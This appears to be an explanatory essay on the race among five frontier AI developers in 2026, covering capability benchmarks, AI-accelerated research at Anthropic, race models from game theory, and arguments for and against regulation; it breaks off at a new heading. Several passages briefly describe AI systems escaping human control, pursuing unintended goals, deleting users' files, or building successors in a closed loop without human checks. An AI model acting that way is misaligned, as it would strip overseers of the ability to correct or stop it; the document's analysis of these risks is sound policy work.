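# Competition among a few frontier AI developers, and the case for government involvement

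## The companies, the race and the choices open to governments

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. As of December 2026, five American companies, known as frontier developers, train models at or near that level. OpenAI makes the GPT models that run ChatGPT. Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, makes the Muse models. xAI, which has belonged to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX since February 2026, makes Grok. Chinese developers trail the leaders by some months.

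The five developers compete for customers, investors, chips and staff. Many observers call this a race, meaning that the rewards for being first or ahead are so large that each developer has reason to favour speed. Favouring speed can reduce safety effort, which is the staff, computing power and time used to make models less likely to cause harm, including delay for testing.

People who argue about the race are usually arguing about whether the competition is likely to end well if governments leave it alone, and about what governments should do. These are separate questions, and answering the first does not settle the second. Someone who thinks the race is very dangerous can still expect a government takeover to make matters worse. It is also possible to think competition has served the public well and want a law requiring companies to test whether a new model would help a novice make a biological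 weapon.

### How close the leaders are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the index in November 2026 (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November gave Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, compared with 169 for the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the new record within about a week. Epoch AI estimates that the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so Fable 5.2's five-point gain over GPT-6 Astra equals about four months of progress at that pace.

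Google is close behind. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, level with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and closer to the top than any Gemini model since February. Scores from different dates are hard to compare. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 and Fable 5.1 164, a few points below the figures Epoch later published for both.

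For all five developers on one scale, a table that Epoch AI compiled in the middle of 2026 is more useful. These are some of its entries:

| Developer | Model | Released | Score | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.3 | 158.4–170.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161.0 | 158.2–169.2 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 155.1 | 152.5–163.0 |
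| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 154.6 | 151.1–162.4 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | April 2026 | 148.9 | 146.2–155.3 |

The ranges for the first four overlap. Only xAI's lies wholly below those of the two leaders.

Who is ahead also depends on the test. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second on its own index in November. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked the same model first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but found it poor at software engineering. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB* test of tax work, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 passed 6% of attempts and Grok 4.7 passed 5%, slightly ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 4.8%. Such small differences mean little when pass rates are this low, but they are a reason not to dismiss the two companies at the back. Leading an index also doesn't mean a model has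 mastered ordinary jobs. When Hong gave six models, including the two leaders, real tasks from Epoch's own work, none reached the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Why the number is small, and why it changes

Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computation. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-5, released a month later. Both figures are speculative. If they are close to right, more computation does not guarantee a higher score, since GPT-5 scored 150.0 to Grok 4's 147.1 with roughly an eighth of the computation.

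Buying chips on that scale takes capital, and the companies already at the frontier have fast-growing revenue to draw on. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) that their combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. The companies spend this revenue on computing power to build better models, which bring in more revenue. A newcomer has to persuade investors to pay for all its computing power in advance.

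The remaining barrier is talent, along with experienced researchers' knowledge of what works at scale. Developers guard this knowledge closely. When Anthropic let outside evaluators study its research in 2026, it removed from their published findings whatever "could accelerate other AI developers" (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

Despite these barriers, the leading companies still change. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 topped its index for roughly a year after the model's release in March 2023, and that by mid-2026 no later model had held the lead for much more than three months. Epoch AI's list of record-holders shows that the best score among models without a separate reasoning stage passed between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google four times from May to December 2024. xAI did not exist before 2023, yet two years later its Grok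 4 matched the score of OpenAI's o3, before the company fell back again. Google went more than seven months without a new proprietary model above its lighter Flash class, then returned to the top three in September 2026 with a model that scored 23 points above its predecessor on a different index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). So a handful of companies have led in any given month since 2023, but a list of them goes out of date quickly.

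### Why timing matters now

AI systems do a growing part of the work of building their successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. If it makes progress much faster, governments will have less time to make decisions. Developers' leads, which are usually short, could then last longer, because the developer with the best internal models would get the most help building the next ones.

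The best outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. A small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, the baseline period given in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

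The factor of two is uncertain. Mowshowitz gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3. Lorica reports that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers, and may not carry over to messier work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so readers have to take the strongest part of the case on trust. METR added that some of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. METR at least had little reason to want this result. Mowshowitz observes that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

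The finding depends a good deal on data about unreleased models. Mowshowitz writes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept its old pace, but the data on internal models rule this out. A regulator who sees only released models would notice the change late.

A doubling in the pace of overall progress implies a much larger boost to the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026) works through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Capability grows through more training compute and through better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. If these two sources used to contribute growth at rates *c* and *s*, and total growth doubles while compute grows as before, algorithms must improve at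 a rate of 2*s* + *c*, which is 2 + *c*/*s* times their old rate. This is three times the old rate if the two sources had contributed equally, and two and a half times if compute had contributed half as much as algorithms. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it.

Better algorithms in turn require both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra's simple model weights the two equally, so output rises with the square root of labour. With the same chips, doubling output takes four times the labour, and trebling it takes nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the faster pace, which raises Cotra's guess for today to about ten times. Anthropic staff have informally reported about twelve times, but self-reports of productivity are weak evidence. The estimate also depends heavily on the equal weighting. If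 labour counted for two thirds instead of half, trebling output would take about five times the labour. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra read the METR findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Days later, in an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than its observations of current models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR separately judged it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning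 threshold, though it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. AI was automating some components of the work, with humans still involved. But in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are in tension, but both could be true. AI can speed up coding and debugging a great deal while the whole process moves little faster, because people or experiments hold up the rest. The October finding is also Google's assessment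 of itself, and it predates several Gemini releases. On present evidence, the acceleration at Anthropic is probably real, its size is uncertain by a factor of about two, and nobody outside the companies knows how far it extends to the others.

What happens next is even more speculative. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in almost every field) within a year. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over that period, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how thoroughly METR looked or what it found. Even much slower progress would be fast compared with the pace of legislation.

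### What people fear, and why good intentions may not be enough

There are four kinds of fear. The first is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment, and people can no longer correct or stop them. The second is misuse, in which someone uses a capable model to cause harm, for instance by attacking a power grid or designing a pathogen. Either could lead to catastrophe, meaning very large and possibly irreversible harm. The third is concentrated power, since a company or government that controls the most capable systems might gain lasting power over everyone else. The fourth is economic disruption, in which jobs disappear faster than workers and public finances can adjust. Reducing one of these risks can make another worse. For example, merging all the developers into a single project ends the race but concentrates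 power in that project.

All of this can happen without reckless or wicked companies. Economists and game theorists have a few terms for how sensible decisions can add up to a bad result.

An externality is a harm or benefit that an action brings to others and that the actor leaves out of its decision. A developer that cuts a month of testing gains a month of sales, but if the model makes a cyberattack possible, most of the harm falls on people who never bought the model.

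The hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not yet happened. With a constant hazard *h*, the chance of a catastrophe within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*ht*), so a hazard of 1% a year gives about an 18% chance over twenty years. Total risk therefore depends on both the size of the hazard and how long it lasts. Slowing development reduces total risk only if the extra time lowers the hazard enough to make up for the longer exposure.

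An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own. Suppose every developer tests for one month, and any that tested for longer would lose its customers. Testing for one month can then be an equilibrium, even though all the developers would prefer that everyone tested for six.

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had held back. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to be careful or to rush, with the payoffs below (A's first, higher is better):

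| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 1 by being careful. A does better by rushing in both cases, and so does B, so they both rush and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful. People disagree about whether the real race has this structure. If rushing is dangerous enough to the company that does it, the 4 might fall below 3. Mutual care would then also be an equilibrium, and each developer would stay careful as long as it trusted the other to do the same.

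### What governments could do

The main proposals run roughly from the least state involvement to the most. The order is a poor guide to how much each would slow development, since a voluntary pause could slow it more than a weak law. Governments can also combine several of them.

1. Self-regulation: each company writes and enforces its own safety policy, under the same general law as any other business.
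2. Coordinated slowing: developers agree on pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, and governments permit or encourage the agreement.
3. Binding regulation: the law imposes duties such as testing, disclosure or licensing on private developers and punishes breaches.
4. Public stakes or a public option: the state buys shares in the developers, or funds one of its own to operate beside them.
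5. Nationalisation: the state takes ownership of the companies or their assets, or, in "soft" nationalisation, gains growing control while they stay in private hands.
6. An international agreement: several states accept common limits on frontier AI, check one another's compliance and enforce the limits at home.

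## The case for leaving several companies to compete

In August 2025 David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House's special adviser on AI and crypto, defended the state of AI competition in a post on X. He called it "Goldilocks", meaning just right, because five major American companies were competing hard at the frontier and none had a monopoly. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints the post in full, and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports on it.

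The best models had similar scores, and companies kept overtaking one another. Sacks concluded that AI was not undergoing the rapid take-off that people who feared catastrophe had expected, in which the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself and leave every rival behind. Sacks also saw a political benefit in the spread of capability. In Sacks's view, the most likely dystopia is an alliance of corporate and state power that censors and controls people, and such an alliance is harder to build when there are several strong companies. Sacks also argued that the system can survive the loss of one company. When ruling out a federal bailout for AI companies, Sacks wrote, "If one fails, others will take its place", as WMBD Radio reported.

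Sacks cautioned that the race could change and that the market could shrink to a few players once the investment boom ends. Fortune (2025) also pointed out that it was unclear which five companies the post referred to.

The observation has held up well, since leads at the frontier are still short, but the inference is weaker. Companies overtaking one another in 2025 shows that no runaway lead had begun by then, but it doesn't rule one out later. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic is the kind of thing one might see before such a lead. A close race is also little evidence of safety, because five companies can be level with one another and all be dangerous. The Goldilocks post is mainly an argument about power, so the case that competition also makes AI better and safer needs other arguments.

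### Lower prices, and inventions that reach the public

The simplest argument is that companies competing for customers have to cut prices and improve what they sell. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), adds that rivalry pushes companies to release what they invent (Corrigan, 2025). Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone monopoly AT&T, invented the answering machine and the speakerphone, but AT&T held them back for fear of hurting its own business. In 1956 an antitrust settlement forced AT&T to license more than 7,800 patents for free. Economists later found that this raised follow-on innovation outside telecommunications by 15%.

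Corrigan does not claim that more competition is always better. A well-known economic study found that the relationship between competition and innovation looks like an upside-down U. Some competition makes companies innovate more, but too much reduces the profits that pay for research and makes it easier for rivals to copy the results. This finding favors a handful of rich developers over a monopoly or a crowded market, but it does not show whether four or fourteen would be better.

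In the Civitas Institute essay *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, Frazier (2026) compares frontier AI to the American telegraph under Western Union. In the 1880s it cost 38 cents to send ten words in the United States and 25 cents to send twenty in England, so Americans paid about three times as much per word. Frazier attributes the lower English price to Europe's more competitive market. The prices suggest that Western Union overcharged, but they don't show that competition made English telegrams cheap, because the British Post Office had run the inland telegraph as a state monopoly since 1870.

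Competition clearly makes powerful AI cheap and easy to get. Sacks estimated in 2025 that open models, which anyone can download and run, gave 80–90% of the capability of the best closed models at 10–20% of the cost. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open model that came close to the best American models at a lower price, according to Quartz (2026). Whether this is good depends partly on who gets the models, since lower prices help attackers as well as hospitals.

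### Different approaches, and no single judge

Competition can also limit the damage from a flaw in any one model. If a whole economy relies on one model, a flaw in it affects everyone, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Several developers are less likely to share a blind spot if they use different methods, but they provide much less protection if they all use the same one. Corrigan warns that American developers already resemble a "digital monoculture" because for years they have all focused on building ever-larger language models.

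Competition also insures against only some risks. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of making a serious error. If harm follows only when all five make it, as when hospitals can switch to any model that still works, the chance is about three in a billion. If one developer's error is enough, as with a model that escapes human control and can't be stopped, the chance is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%. Adding developers makes the first kind of disaster less likely and the second kind more likely. Frazier accepts that more companies at the frontier may raise the risk of losing control of AI or of criminals stealing a model, but argues that concentration makes stagnation certain, while the dangers of competition are only possible. But a small chance of an irreversible disaster can easily be worse than certain stagnation, so this argument works only if the chance is very small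 or the harm is limited.

Rivals also have a reason to look for each other's mistakes, because they can win customers by publishing them. A monopolist has no competitor to expose a bad test result that it hides. This scrutiny works best on products already on sale, since rivals can't inspect a model that a developer uses only internally, and they have little to gain from publicising a flaw that their own models share. Having more companies also gives more researchers the deep access to frontier models that safety research needs.

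Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes markets as a discovery process. Nobody knows in advance which designs and business models will work, so many companies try different ones and customers choose among them. Under government ownership, officials would have to choose which companies and technical solutions to support. Thierer objects to partial ownership for the same reason, and fears that government ownership would harm free speech as well as innovation.

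Frazier adds that officials tend to judge new risks more harshly than familiar ones. A drug regulator that approves a harmful drug gets blamed, while few people notice the patients who die waiting for a good one. An AI regulator with the same bias might hold back a new training method that is safer than the old one. Frazier and Sacks also worry about regulatory capture, in which established companies use rules to keep out competitors.

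These writers all accept some regulation. Thierer accepts taxes and rules that apply to every industry. In July 2026 Sacks called for "permissionless innovation" with measures targeted at particular risks, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He opposes requiring official approval before each release, which he compares to the DMV, the American office that issues driving licences (Kahn, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, 2026). Kahn replies that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

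Some supporters of competition want the government to do more. Frazier notes that OpenAI has about 60% of the consumer market and calls the signs of new competition "faint and flickering". Frazier therefore wants public datasets, publicly funded computing power and shared research on alignment. Corrigan expects the market to become less competitive if left alone, because the big technology companies control the chips, the data and the routes to customers. Corrigan's suggested remedies include antitrust enforcement. If they are right, a government that wants four or five rivals in ten years will have to intervene.

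### What customers can and cannot punish

The most important safety argument for competition is that customers will avoid dangerous products. Frazier argues that if two laboratories sold equally capable models, a large company would prefer the safer one, since an accident would lose it money and damage its reputation. He suggests that some companies may be slower to adopt xAI's Grok than ChatGPT for this reason. Insurers and company boards would also push companies toward safer models.

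Self-driving cars are the best real example of competition rewarding safety. Waymo expanded cautiously and now leads the industry on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, had worse safety outcomes and had to close. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax, and Uber had to sell it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, discuss these cases in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and think that safety helped to cause the commercial results. But customers were only partly responsible, since Cruise fell behind largely because a regulator took away its licence.

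Social media companies, by contrast, competed to build more absorbing feeds, and the market did little to stop them. Any harm from a feed is harder to trace than harm from a car crash, where everyone can see what happened and whose car it was. Researchers still argue over whether recommendation algorithms have anything to do with teenage depression.

Customers can enforce safety only if they can tell which product is safer and are themselves harmed by unsafe ones. Narayanan and Kapoor list industries where one or both conditions were missing, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation. Companies in each competed by cutting safety until regulation made them bear the consequences.

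Frontier AI meets these conditions for some harms. A business notices when an AI agent deletes its files or invents a legal case, and can switch to another developer the next month. This gives developers a strong reason to make models that follow instructions, and some of that work should also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect poorly controlled AI to be too unreliable to make business sense. But dangerous models do not always perform badly, and one that worked perfectly for its buyer while also giving good advice to a terrorist would still sell.

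A buyer gains little by avoiding such a model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it has 50 million customers and a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that costs 330 million Americans $500 billion in total. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, or $100 per customer. If risk falls in proportion to use, each customer who switches to a harmless rival reduces the country's expected harm by $100 a year. That customer's own share of the reduction is $100 divided by 330 million, far less than a cent. Even a perfectly informed and fairly public-spirited buyer might not pay an extra $5 a month for the safer model, and a selfish one wouldn't pay anything.

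People sometimes reward conduct that doesn't benefit them directly. Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in early 2026, after the company refused demands from the Pentagon. But that dispute was front-page news, and a company that spent six more weeks testing for biological risks probably wouldn't see a similar rush of downloads.

### Making companies pay afterwards

Defenders of the market reasonably reply that liability law can make developers pay for harm that market prices leave out, because people harmed by a product can sue the company responsible. If a developer expects to pay for all the damage its model does, a 1% chance of $10 billion in damage costs it $100 million on average, so it will spend $50 million to remove the risk. The developer, which knows most about its own model, works out the cheapest way to avoid the harm, and no official has to decide which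 tests to run. Insurers can also charge careless companies higher premiums, so that those companies pay for the risk before anything goes wrong.

For ordinary accidents, legal liability is probably the best argument for light regulation, but the argument weakens as harms grow. A company can't pay out more than it is worth, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. A developer worth $400 billion that causes $4 trillion of damage will pay at most a tenth of it, so at most a tenth of the harm enters its calculations. Insurance would pay the rest only if someone were willing to sell trillions of dollars of cover. A severe enough catastrophe might also leave no working court to hear the claim.

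If an attacker used three companies' models and a search engine, a court would also struggle to determine which of them caused the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer liability to restrictions that apply before any harm occurs, but they accept that causation is often uncertain and that the threat of lawsuits can discourage useful development. Frazier shares the worry about lawsuits, arguing that under vague standards a developer may stick to familiar methods it can defend in court, even when an untried method would be safer.

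Clear rules would help the market work better. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the use of small drones in the United States grew quickly after the aviation regulator settled their legal status in 2016. Lawmakers could similarly define reasonable care for AI developers or require them to carry insurance. Either step would require a government to act first.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders answered the fear that competition punishes caution with an idea the company calls a "race to the top." They hoped a careful company could build models as good as anyone's and make money, showing that safety is compatible with profit. Customers would start to expect the same care from other companies, researchers would prefer to work for the careful one, and regulators would ask why its rivals could not do the same, so the rivals would copy it.

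Anthropic's main instrument was the Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original version set out levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to pause development if its models reached a level before the safeguards were ready. The company hoped publishing the policy would encourage others to follow, according to AI News' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*.

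Other companies published frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and GovAI notes that such frameworks became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. If Anthropic caused this, it is a real achievement. Dubach objects in *Two Anthropics* (2026) that pressure from regulators on all the companies at once could explain the resemblance equally well.

Anthropic's pause commitment lasted until February 2026, when the company said it would no longer delay potentially dangerous development if it lacked a significant lead over its rivals, as Purnell reported in *Anthropic adds caveat to AI safety policy in race against rivals*. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied to critics that the policy had always allowed for changes if other developers didn't make similar commitments. That is a fair defence of Anthropic's honesty,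 but it counts against the race-to-the-top theory, because the race was supposed to bring other developers along.

A race to the top should work best for the kinds of safety that sell, which are those buyers can see or benefit from directly. Rivals copy a published safety policy because it is cheap and visible. They also copy improvements in how reliably models follow instructions, because these please customers. A long pause is expensive and mostly protects people who aren't customers, so copying it loses money.

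Anthropic has not relied on the market alone. Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that the company had supported state laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results. Disclosure helps buyers compare companies but does not make them bear the harm. By that month Anthropic was also proposing that the government should be able to block models that fail independent safety tests.

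### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" gives the fullest argument for having many actors, and the argument doesn't depend on companies being careful. They see AI as important but normal, like electricity, and expect it to change the economy over decades because organisations take a long time to adopt new tools. They also expect it to remain under human control, so they argue that the main defences against its dangers should sit where the harm would occur rather than inside the model.

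Their example is fraudulent email. A request for a persuasive message may not reveal whether it came from a marketer or a thief. Training a model to refuse such requests would block honest users, while a determined thief could split the job into innocent-looking parts. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work against the thief whichever model wrote the message. The equivalent defenses against biological weapons are screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling dangerous materials.

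They call this approach resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover, and contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands. Their follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), argues that nonproliferation worked tolerably for nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and open models trail the best closed ones by only months. To keep control, a government would have to restrict open models, then access to closed ones, then perhaps the movement of researchers. A single breakthrough that made training cheaper could still defeat these controls, leaving a society that had relied on them with no other defences.

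The argument is strong where defenders have time and money. Software companies have spent decades learning to find and fix their own weaknesses, often with the same tools that attackers use. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, small hospitals and local power companies, which have not done this, to be at real risk. They also admit that governments have invested far too little in resilience. If open models catch up within months, weak defenders have only those months to prepare, which is a reason to want a slightly longer delay as well as better defences.

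The journalist Derek Thompson doubts the comparison with earlier technologies, arguing in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI is abnormal because it develops dangerous abilities its makers did not foresee. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) also rejects the comparison but argues that the policy conclusions may still be right, because slowing down would weaken defenders while attackers kept improving.

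Narayanan and Kapoor "cautiously" recommend promoting competition and open models, with more reservations than some of the people who cite them. They sort their proposals by whether each would still help if their view of AI turned out to be wrong. Early-warning systems and whistleblower protections pass this test, but promoting competition and open models does not, because it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They want governments to be ready to change course.

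In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the link with past experience, which might call for such a change. In a September note, Narayanan argued that AI doing most research tasks need not be dangerous, provided people still oversee the process at enough points. Human control could fail in a closed loop, in which AI systems build their successors without people, and Narayanan considers such a loop a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a model uses. Competing developers have an obvious reason to close that loop, since each human check slows them down.

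## The case that competition makes every developer take more risk

The main argument against leaving developers to compete starts from three claims: being first brings very large rewards, safety work slows a developer down, and a catastrophe would harm every developer, whichever one caused it. If all three are true, each developer will take more risk than they would all choose if they decided together.

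An example with invented numbers shows how competition leads developers to take more risk. Suppose four developers, each worth $200 billion, are deciding whether to spend an extra month testing their next models. Each developer that skips the month adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy all four companies. Skipping it also brings in $5 billion, of which $1 billion comes from selling a month earlier and $4 billion from customers who would otherwise have gone to a rival. The developer's own expected loss is 1% of $200 billion, or $2 billion, so it skips the month and expects to come out $3 billion ahead. The other three face the same choice and skip it too. The $4 billion gains then cancel out, because they came from taking one another's customers. Each developer is left with $1 billion from earlier sales and an expected loss of $8 billion from the four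 added points of risk.

Each developer ignored $6 billion of expected harm to the other three and counted $4 billion as a gain when it was only a rival's loss. A binding agreement among the four would deal with both problems. It could still leave too much risk for the public, because the companies' combined value of $800 billion doesn't include everyone else's lives and property.

### Adding up the risks

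A cruder version of the argument is based on the number of developers rather than their incentives. If each of *n* developers independently has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 5%, that chance is 5% for one developer, 18.5% for four and 22.6% for five.

The formula is correct, but it can mislead because developers' failures are probably correlated. If the only danger is a flaw they all share, the total risk is 5% however many developers there are. If instead there is a 2% chance of a shared flaw, and independent failures make up the rest of each developer's 5%, the total risk for five developers is about 16%.

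The first developer to reach some very advanced level might also determine the outcome for the others, for instance because its AI could prevent later disasters. Only that developer's 5% would then count. This is a big assumption, and it doesn't fit misuse, because a criminal can use the fifth-best model too.

Most importantly, each developer's risk, *p*, may depend on the number of developers, *n*. With five developers, the total risk is 14% if better scrutiny cuts each one's risk to 3%, but 34% if rivalry raises it to 8%. Five independent developers would each need to cut their risk to about 1% to be as safe together as one developer with a 5% risk. The counting formula can't show whether *p* rises or falls as *n* grows, so economists and others have built models of how developers choose their level of risk.

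### *Racing to the Precipice*

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that became a journal article in 2016. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability *c*, which the model draws at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*. The team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with dropping precautions. If *μ* is 0.5, the least capable team can beat the most capable one by dropping its precautions. If *μ* is 5, dropping them makes up only a fifth of the possible gap in capability.

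A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and when it is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se* to the team, so its expected gain from the cut is *εse*/*μ*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning without the cut, and in that case the cut only makes its AI more dangerous, which gives an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

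With more teams, each is less likely to win and therefore less likely to suffer from its own recklessness, but it gains just as much from cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues then give the teams more information. If each of the *n* teams knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so weaker teams take more risk. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. The leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, the highest safety level at which the runner-up has no reason to undercut it. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a gap of 0.1, the leader's safety level is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%.

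The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when *μ* is 2:

| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams raise the risk in every row. More information also raises it, although with five teams it hardly matters whether each team knows only about itself or about its rivals too. Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk.

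However, adding teams makes the race safer when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams gamble in this situation, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak. Learning about rivals can also reduce the risk when both *μ* and enmity are low. With two teams, *μ* at 0.5 and enmity at 0.2, the risk is 72% if each team knows only its own capability and 35% if both know everything, because a leader who sees even a modest gap can be careful without losing the lead.

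The harmful effect of information depends on the strong assumption that the slightest lead decides the race. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft, let luck partly determine the winner. In their model, the race was often safer when teams knew their rivals' capabilities than when they knew only their own, because teams that learned they were far apart competed less hard. They also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The more the losers' carelessness mattered, the more dangerous the race became, partly because losers tend to take fewer precautions and partly because each team relied on the others to be careful.

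This second change makes the model more like frontier AI, where a developer in third place can also release something dangerous. The luck is relevant too, because the lead changes often. But the original model still gives a reason to worry about a close race, because small gaps make the leader drop its precautions. Sacks, by contrast, treated the small gaps between leading companies as reassuring.

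Enmity is the part of the model that people can most easily change. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every developer to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If each developer pledges half the prize to causes, and values money given to them at 60% of money it keeps, enmity falls by more than a third. Developers then compete less recklessly because there is less to win. The pledge is difficult to enforce because a company that has just built transformative AI may be hard to sue.

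### When firms race for something they expect to regret

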